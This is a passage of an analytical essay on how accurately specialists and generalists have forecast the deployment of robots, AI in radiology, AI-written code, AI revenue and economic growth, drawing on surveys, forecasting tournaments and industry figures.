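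By 2008 the market had slowed, partly because of the financial crisis, which halted the trend towards automation, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009). Robot supply rose by almost 4% in Asia that year, fell in the Americas and stagnated in Europe, so world growth must have been below 4%. The 6% forecast was too high for that year. Specialists in a mature technology evidently made forecasts that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the business cycle explains these errors better than habitual optimism does.

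The market for robot arms is still growing slowly. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 in 2025, and that output has been doubling about every eight years. At that pace it would reach roughly 870,000 in 2030. Deloitte expects annual robot shipments to double to 1 million by then, which is above the trend if both figures count the same machines.

Some newer products have spread much faster. According to Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026), the head of the Chinese company MechMind told a Davos panel in January 2026 that it had delivered more than 10,000 intelligent robots in 12 months, more than in its previous eight years combined. Four-legged robots show that machines can spread quickly in the physical world if they don't need hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 81,000 were made in 2025, with output doubling every ten months, as companies bought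 them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

### Humanoids built and humanoids at work

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person so that it can, in principle, take over a person's job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. But they also found that most humanoids "can't do much genuinely useful work", and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. Such sales are weak evidence of how many robots employers will put to work.

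Output is far below targets. The American company Agility Robotics makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year at its factory, at most 5% of its stated target of 10,000.

Tesla has announced much bigger numbers for its humanoid, Optimus. In September 2026 it was building several hundred a week, but the hands were breaking, suppliers couldn't keep up and the robots couldn't transfer what they had learned to new tasks, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. A year at that rate would equal or exceed the whole world's 2025 output of humanoids. But the rate is still short of the 1,000 a week that Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, reported as the target in October, and far below Musk's ambition of 20,000 a week, reported by Tiarsmith (2026) in *Elon Musk Wants To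 Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week*. That ambition matches the plan for a line that can build 1 million a year, which appears in EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

Musk's latest date is the fourth quarter of 2027, when he expects Tesla to build a useful Optimus at scale. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that he gave the same window in October but no number of robots. Without a number, it will be hard to call the forecast wrong. If Tesla was building 400 a week in September 2026 and doubles that every six months, the recent pace for the industry, it would be building about 2,000 a week by November 2027. People could still disagree about whether that was large scale or only a tenth of the ambition, and the production figure would not show whether the robots were useful.

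Forecasts for homes vary even more. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. Bank of America, which forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060, doesn't expect them in homes until the 2040s, according to Fortune (2026). For the near term, it cites a projection by the research firm Counterpoint that warehouses, car plants and other factories will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027.

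Many people inside the industry are more cautious than its loudest executives. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that many leaders of humanoid companies wanted to temper expectations. One founder, a former Apple engineer, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Agility's chief technology officer said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Self-driving engineers similarly told Paul Christiano in 2016 that he was too optimistic, so the boldest announcements are a poor guide to what these specialists think.

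### How many could factories make?

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed the breakthrough would come at the end of 2027, when manufacturers would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year.

They began with the outside view, using past cases in which demand for a complicated product jumped. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and by 2.8 a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber grew even faster from almost nothing, but the industry still took four years to build. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value. Applying that increase to humanoids gives an estimate of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

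Denain and Rivière then looked at how quickly factories could be built and supplied with parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, but a new plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Most parts are plentiful, and the scarcest are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a small motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If nobody else uses any, the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, half of what Tesla's line alone is meant to build. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to expand, and conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

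In this case, working through the steps (the inside view) produced a lower forecast than looking at similar cases (the outside view). Whether the inside view makes people too optimistic, as is usually argued, depends on what they look for. An analyst who lists the parts that could run out will find reasons for delay that a company listing its own milestones may miss. The outside view also depends heavily on the choice of trend. Extending the doubling of recent years would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which Denain and Rivière regard as much more speculative than their other figures.

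Putting humanoids in 10% of American households would take about 13 million robots. If output grows at a constant percentage rate between their estimates of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories will make about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years. The forecast would be wrong even if every one of them went to an American home, and the production estimates already assume a breakthrough in what the robots can do within about a year from now.

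### A roboticist's dates for household help

Brooks has sold more robots than almost anyone else who makes forecasts about them. His 2018 predictions covered several kinds of general-purpose robot. As with his car predictions, most of the dates are the earliest he thought something might happen.

| Prediction | Not before | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No demonstration so far, and the product dates are "in real danger" |
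| A robot that helps old people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Nobody has shown even one of these tasks working again and again |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration, and probably nothing in use this decade |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030 | Slow progress, though suction grippers have improved a lot |

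None of these predictions has turned out too pessimistic. Brooks, a well-known sceptic, wrote in January 2026 that he had expected more progress on many of these problems than he has seen. In 2018 he assumed that governments would fund basic research on elder care as populations aged, an assumption he now calls far too optimistic. His experience suggests that over-optimism about robots extends beyond the people selling them.

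He is a strict judge here too. Small four-legged robots handle steps better than humanoids do, but he doesn't count them as home robots because they flail their legs, are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. Someone who asked only whether a robot could move around a cluttered house might give them some credit. Food delivery robots also fail his test, because a person loads the food, the customer takes it out and a remote operator stands by.

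Brooks has money at stake as well. His company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. His scepticism suits his business, just as optimism suits Tesla's. But it is hard to attribute his scepticism to a dislike of humanoids, because his research group began building them in 1992 and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body. He has published a slide from 1998 containing what he describes as pretty much the sales pitch that humanoid companies use today.

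Forecasts for household robots seem to have missed for a different reason than forecasts for robotaxis. Waymo's cars could already drive themselves around one suburb in 2019, and the main delay was in expanding the service. Robots that can help an old person out of bed haven't reached a comparable stage, so forecasters who expected them by now were wrong about what robots would be able to do.

### Why hands are harder than wheels

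Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel as they work. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists the supply of high-quality training data as one of the main factors in how fast robots will improve.

Usually, a person collects such data by steering a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and a neural network is then trained to copy the movements. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes with approval his colleague Benjie Holson, a roboticist, on the weaknesses of this method. The person steering can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. The resulting movements are accurate to about one to three centimetres, which is good enough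 for folding towels but not for doing up a button.

Tesla and the humanoid company Figure are relying on video of people at work, which is much cheaper to collect. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and a camera records none of what they detect. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech because engineers already knew from decades of telephone research which parts of the sound mattered, and that nobody has done that work for touch.

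Brooks's best evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes four times as long, although her eyes and muscles work as well as before. A reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands. The films show the value of touch, but the numbed woman had no time to adapt, so a robot designed to work without touch might lose less speed than she did.

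Engineers can also work around robots' poor dexterity. Suction cups conform to whatever they grip, so a warehouse robot needs little skill to use them, and packaging companies have changed their plastics to suit them. Denain and Rivière point out that the startup Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers, and that many early jobs in logistics and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. Brooks also expects a large market for specialised grippers, but he disputes the claim that one machine will do everything a person can.

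Wear is another obstacle. Two-fingered grippers have held up in factories since the 1960s, but according to Brooks nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Each hand of the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motors and related parts that move it), and any of them can break.

Safety rules are harder to meet for a robot that has to balance. An industrial robot must have a red button that cuts power to its motors. Pressing it stops a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a walking humanoid may fall on whoever pressed it. Larger robots are more dangerous because one that is twice as tall, wide and deep has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to catch itself when it stumbles. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, and he doesn't expect such robots to be certified for work among people until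 someone finds a safer way to make them walk. Smaller humanoids are less dangerous, but they are too weak to hold up an old person who is falling. This is a particular problem for home care, one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoid robots.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The match experiment gives a rough idea of how much poor touch would reduce a robot's output. A person who repeats a seven-second task throughout an eight-hour shift completes it about 4,100 times. A robot working at a quarter of that speed would complete it about 1,030 times in the same shift. Even if it worked 24 hours without a break, it would complete the task about 3,090 times, three-quarters of the person's total for one shift.

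A robot's price matters less than how long it lasts. One of Rethink's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, equivalent to four years of continuous operation, before its owner shut it down in late 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that a humanoid costs $70,000.

| | Lasts 35,236 hours | Lasts 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot per hour of running | $2 | $35 |
| Cost per hour of human work replaced, at a quarter of human speed | $8 | $140 |

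A slow robot would be cheap labour if it lasted as long as the Sawyer did, but would cost more than almost any worker it replaced if it wore out after a year of single shifts. These figures exclude electricity, repairs and supervision. If an operator paid $20 an hour had to watch the robot constantly, supervision alone would add $80 to the cost of replacing one hour of human work. According to Brooks, humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a remote operator as of January 2026.

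### Would generalists have done better?

Specialists were too optimistic about general-purpose robots, but that doesn't show that generalists would have been more accurate. None of the forecasts for household robots, factory arms or humanoids has a matching forecast from superforecasters or an open crowd. The nearest comparison is Walsh's 2017 survey, in which ordinary readers expected machines to match people at most jobs decades earlier than roboticists did. If asked, those readers might well have given earlier dates for household robots too.

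Simple rules give some idea of what a generalist might have said. Someone who assumed in 2004 that sales of factory robots would keep growing at the previous year's 19% would have been 2 percentage points too high, much closer than the Federation's specialists were. But this rule can't predict a slump, because it uses last year's growth as the forecast for this year. For general-purpose household robots, the rule "not this year" has been right every year so far, but it can't predict when they will arrive.

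Specialists disagree widely about when humanoid robots will be useful. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem", while Brooks wrote that September that even minimally dexterous ones were more than ten years from profitable use, as Scientific American reported. Both know far more about robots than most forecasters do. A generalist would have to decide which of them to believe, and should consider that Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks sells a rival kind of robot.

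Better evidence will come as forecasting questions about robotics resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute says LEAP has put such questions to its panel, so its experts and superforecasters can be scored against each other, though few of those experts are likely to have built a robot. Epoch AI has also published a series of robotics questions on Metaculus, where anyone can answer, including people who make robot parts.

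## Jobs, business use and revenue: forecasts of economic adoption

A program that reads medical scans doesn't have to handle physical objects, and hospitals already store the scans as digital files. So if forecasts about robots failed only because the physical world is difficult, a forecast about radiology should have done better. The best-known test is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. The five years ended in 2021, and the ten, which many retellings leave out, end in 2026.

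The economist Joshua Gans was there, found the argument compelling, and recalls that nobody else on the stage objected. He now distinguishes Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the diagnosis of images from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew as much as anyone about what neural networks would be able to detect in images, but his advice also depended on how hospitals divide up work, what insurers pay for and how many scans doctors order, which were outside his field.

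### A decade of radiology

Part of the forecast came true almost at once. CheXNet, an AI model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Companies have since built models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases, and US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. But by 2021 no system could do everything a radiologist does with a scan. In June 2026 Hinton said AI was taking over the reading of scans "in a much slower time scale than I predicted", according to Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026).

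Meanwhile, the number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist's estimate cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

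Vacancies and pay are weaker evidence than they look, because warnings like Hinton's may have caused some of the shortage. In 2020, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of US radiology training places, as students decided that the career was too risky, according to Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*. By 2024, the number choosing the field had nearly doubled. Training takes five or six years, so students who were put off in 2020 would otherwise only now be starting work as radiologists, though foreign graduates may have taken some of the places. The 25% rise in workload between 2018 and early 2025 is harder to explain this way.

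### From a test score to a lost job

An AI model has to do much more than score well on a test before a hospital can employ fewer radiologists. First, it has to work on ordinary patients. Developers usually train these models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, and Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

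The program also has to look for everything at once, but most models are designed to answer one question about one kind of image. About 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. In a demonstration Wachter describes, a system found a fracture in one bone of the forearm but missed another an inch away because its makers hadn't trained it on the second bone. A patient with unexplained weight loss could have any of hundreds of diseases. Makers need a separate regulatory approval for each disease they want to detect, and each approval can cost more than $1 million.

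If a doctor stays in charge, software is useful only if it makes the doctor better or faster. Earlier software often did neither. By 2010, American clinicians were reading about 74% of mammograms with computer assistance. But researchers found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers. In a 2004 trial, specialists using computer prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many of those using prompts seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

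Letting software sign reports without a doctor creates different problems, because the hospital would lose income and take on more risk. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients.

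Even a program that could legally read every scan would replace only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on reading, each scan would take 82% as much of a radiologist's time as before. If the number of scans also grew by 25%, as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, the total work would rise by about 2.5% (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025).

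Even if AI read every scan, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans had grown by 56%, assuming their other work grew in proportion. Imaging has grown that much before. American use per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, and within a year radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans.

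These results depend heavily on the 36%. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If someone spends 90% of the day reading images and that work is fully automated, the number of scans would have to grow tenfold to fill the day again.

The tools can save labour under the right conditions. A Swedish study randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard mammography, in which two radiologists read every image, or to a system in which AI looked first and a single radiologist confirmed the images that seemed clear. According to Wachter, the AI-assisted screening found 20% more cancers with 44% less reading. Sweden could save this labour without changing who was responsible, because a doctor still saw every image.

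Hinton's explanation in 2026 covers two of these steps. He hadn't considered that cheaper scans would lead doctors to order more of them. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, but when asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

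People who studied the job had been more careful. Gans and his co-authors examined radiologists' work in their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, from choosing which image to take to overruling the machine. The Mayo Clinic's chair of radiology told *The New York Times* in 2025 that radiologists there had not expected AI to replace them either, in a passage reproduced in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025). He was recalling this opinion after events had confirmed it, and radiologists had an obvious reason to hold it, but they also knew what the work involved.

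### Ninety per cent of whose code?

On 10 March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to specify what to build and make the main design decisions, so he wasn't forecasting immediate job losses.

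The first deadline passed on 10 September 2025. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, or whether it included code that someone runs once and throws away. The available figures vary depending on whose code and what kind of code they cover.

| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US contributors to GitHub, a public code-sharing site | December 2024 | 30% |
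| Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% |
| Anthropic, according to Amodei | September 2025 | "70, 80, 90 percent" |
| Anthropic, according to an outside estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |

The Google figures come from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and Amodei's come from *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). The outside estimate comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The estimate counts only code that staff merged into shared projects, and relies partly on private conversations with employees.

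Amodei's forecast was badly wrong about programming in general. Even Google, which develops its own AI models, was about 40 percentage points short of the predicted 90% in the autumn of 2025. The forecast was probably wrong about Anthropic too, but by less. Redwood Research believed that a minority of teams there had reached 90%, and that the company as a whole might come close if one counted throwaway scripts. In an interview that autumn, Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but changed this to "on many teams" when the interviewer pressed him.

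AI's share of the code can reach 90% if the piece of work is small enough. In September 2025 Armin Ronacher, who created several widely used programming tools, estimated that AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company (Willison, 2025, *Armin Ronacher*). His estimate was better evidence than a chief executive's word because he had no AI model to sell, but it covered only one component.

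The twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because Amodei said only that it "may" come true. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying AI wrote all of their code, while many other software companies gave much lower figures. At the leading laboratories, his forecast was therefore too early by months rather than years. Redwood Research read the first forecast as a median of about four and a half months, and thought nine to fifteen months was more likely for Anthropic. Google hadn't reached 90% after thirteen months.

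According to Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said in early 2026 that AI was already writing 90% of lines of code "at least at some places", and called this "a very weak criterion". He said that writing 90% of the lines is very different from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and that a 90% fall in demand for engineers would be different again. He expects all of these eventually.

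Developers can use AI to write a large share of their code while increasing their output only slightly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions by 200,000 developers between 2018 and the end of 2024. Comparing each developer's output at different levels of AI use, they found that going from none to 30% raised the number of contributions by 2.4%. The researchers consider this estimate conservative, and in laboratory experiments programmers with AI finished tasks 21–55% faster. The figures also predate the agents that now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories. Even so, a forecaster who correctly predicted the 30% and assumed that output would rise in proportion would have greatly overestimated the productivity gain.

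### Nearly twice the expected revenue

AI revenue, by contrast, was higher than the median forecast in a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median respondent predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, but forecast combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The outcome was $30.4 billion.

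AI Digest had recruited these respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reported that about 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though mostly no more than five years, and that half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They count as AI specialists, if junior ones, but few probably had special knowledge of the companies' sales.

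Part of the error came from the survey itself. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8.

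Some respondents might have forecast the full-year total, which would be smaller, instead of the yearly rate at the end of the year. Epoch AI doubted that this explained much. Of the 33 people who gave their reasoning, nine clearly referred to the yearly rate and two to the full-year total.

The respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They therefore did not consistently overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on society.

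Anthropic's growth shows why a sensible forecaster might have guessed too low. Amodei told Patel that the company's revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Anyone who had assumed another tenfold increase would have been about right, but revenue can't keep growing that fast for long because the economy isn't big enough. Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

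He has also said that in 2019 he and his colleagues expected AI models to be earning billions of dollars and helping to write code within five years. That was roughly correct, a counterexample to the idea that people who sell AI always expect success too soon. But he recalled the prediction in 2025, after it had come true, so it deserves less weight than the survey, whose organisers recorded every answer in advance.

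### One office, several adoption rates

Revenue measures what customers pay, but it is a poor guide to how much of their work has changed. Other measures can give very different impressions of the same workplace. For example, an office might have 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Fifteen use AI for an hour every day, 35 use it for one hour a week, and 50 never use it. In this example, people get a quarter more done in an hour with AI.

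| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at all | 50% |
| Employees who use it daily | 15% |
| Working hours that involve AI | 2.8% |
| Increase in output | 0.7% |

A forecast of "50% adoption" was right by the first measure and far too high by the third. Profit might not rise, because the office has to pay for the software and makes or saves money only if it can sell the extra work or pay for fewer hours.

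Figures on actual adoption show the same spread. An estimated 48% of radiologists were using AI in 2024, according to one investigation. But in a 2025 survey of people who had begun testing or using AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success, according to Mousa. In programming, Daniotti and colleagues valued the 30% share of code written by AI at $9.6–14.4 billion a year to the American economy using their own estimate of its effect on output, and at $64–96 billion using results from randomised trials.

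Hours are probably the best single measure of how much work has changed, and LEAP uses this measure in its question about AI-assisted work hours. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked their own respondents about the same quantity and gave an estimate of 3.35% for 2024. The median economist expected 10.1% in 2030, or growth of about 20% a year, and 40% in 2050. It is too early to score these forecasts, but 20% a year looks cautious given that the AI industry's revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. However, revenue can also rise because existing users pay more or because people use AI at home, so hours and revenue need not grow together.

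Amodei and Patel disagreed about why the use of AI lags behind its abilities. Amodei said that a large company adopts a coding tool many months after individual developers do, because it has to consult lawyers, set security permissions and sometimes rewrite old software. Many economists expect such complementary changes to be slow. Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the AI can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes much longer to settle in than an AI that can read all of a company's messages in minutes. If Patel is right, use could rise quickly once the systems improve. Amodei's explanation implies that some delay will remain even then, though he still expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology.

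### What has happened to jobs

The clearest signs that AI is affecting employment are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others, and by August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among early-career workers, but Karger and colleagues point out in their review that it wasn't strongly linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI. Something else, such as weaker demand in those industries, may explain part of the decline. In the United States, other researchers have found that wages in highly exposed sectors haven't fallen and that the overall mix of occupations has barely changed.

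Gans regards radiology as reassuring for other workers, because it looked like one of the jobs most at risk and has done well. But radiologists have protections that many workers lack, including a licence, insurers who insist on a human signature, and patients who will use more scans if scans get cheaper. The reader who objected to Mousa's figures expected software developers to fare differently for that reason. Hinton now makes a similar distinction, expecting AI to replace call centre staff because people won't make many more complaints if answering them gets cheaper. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple calls were letting their staff spend longer on the difficult ones.

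Some work is already almost fully automated. According to Mousa, automated systems make 94% of content removal decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. This work requires no licence, and a wrong decision usually does little harm.

### Five groups forecast the American economy

Karger and colleagues compared specialists' and generalists' forecasts on economic questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents received historical data and rules for resolving each question, and took eight hours on average. They forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their overall expectations and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, is just as reliable and costs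 no more. The scenario doesn't specify how widely people use it.

The table gives median forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. For comparison, GDP growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, and participation was 62.6% in January 2025. Karger and colleagues combined the AI company staff and policy researchers into one group in most of their results.

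| Group | Respondents | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, rapid AI progress | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% | 58.2% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

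The groups gave almost the same forecasts for 2030. None expected upheaval on the scale that some company heads have warned of. The median economist expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. In the rapid scenario, people who work on AI expected economic growth of 5.3% a year, which is more than economists expected but far below the 30% that some theorists have discussed.

Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them, so a forecaster's group is a poor guide to their forecast. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6% and superforecasters 45%. But among the AI company staff and policy researchers alone, a quarter put it at 16.5% or lower and another quarter at 60% or higher.

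Superforecasters did expect less use of very capable AI than the other groups. Assuming rapid progress, they expected it to assist with 33% of work hours in 2050, while economists expected 62% and the AI specialists 60%. This fits the idea that generalists expect slower adoption even when they accept that the technology works, but it doesn't show that they are right. If progress isn't rapid, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

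In late 2025, LEAP's experts and superforecasters also made similar forecasts about hiring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About 7% of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019. The median expert expected the share to be 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%. The experts expected three companies with at most five full-time employees to be worth $10 billion each by 2032, while the superforecasters said 2033 and the public 2031.

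The five-group study has some weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, or about 2.5%. These included only two of the famous economists they had hoped to include. Only 35% of the economists worked in North America, though all the questions were about the United States. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed little. The prizes went to respondents who explained their forecasts well, because rewarding accuracy would have meant waiting until at least 2030.

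It is also unclear who counts as a specialist. An engineer at an AI company knows more than most people about what the next model will do. But Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve, so the engineer's knowledge concerns the less important part of the question. The economists are better placed, but 43 of the 69 were chosen for their work on growth and technological change rather than on AI, and academic economists don't usually forecast next year's GDP for a living.

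People who forecast economic growth for a living mostly expect less of it than the five groups do. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecast of 2.5% with nine forecasts by government agencies, international organisations and private firms. Eight of the nine ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%, and only the White House budget office was higher, at 2.8%. If growth turns out to be 2%, most of these forecasters will have been closer than all five groups. But that would prove little about AI, because a recession or a trade war can change growth by more than half a percentage point. The result also won't show which of the five groups understood AI best, because their median forecasts for 2030 are at most 0.1 percentage points apart and will score almost the same whatever happens.

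## Whether the same forecasters err in opposite directions on capability and deployment

The claim is that specialists overestimate deployment but not capability, while generalists underestimate capability but judge deployment about right. Economic forecasts alone can't show whether errors change direction in this way. Testing the claim requires forecasts of both capability and deployment from the same people, along with the outcomes for both.

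Very little evidence compares the same forecasters' errors on capability and deployment. The 2022 tournament comes closest, because experts and superforecasters both answered questions on AI test scores and on the spread of climate technology. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers covered only capability, but it can show whether errors change direction for some other reason. In LEAP, both groups have answered questions about AI capability and deployment, but most of the outcomes are years away.

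### Six questions from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with nearly equal numbers of experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups could therefore learn from each other, which probably brought their answers closer together than separate surveys would have.

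Four of the resolved questions were about AI performance on tests. Three used the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (reading questions about long passages). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

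| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups' forecasts were much too low. All four events happened, but the experts' probabilities add up to about one expected success and the superforecasters' to 0.4. The average signed error was −0.75 for the experts and −0.90 for the superforecasters.

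The experts' forecasts were closer on all four results. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But if a single advance in language models caused all four, they would be only about two to four times as probable, and the experts' lead could easily be luck.

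Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much.

| Question about 2024 | Outcome | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
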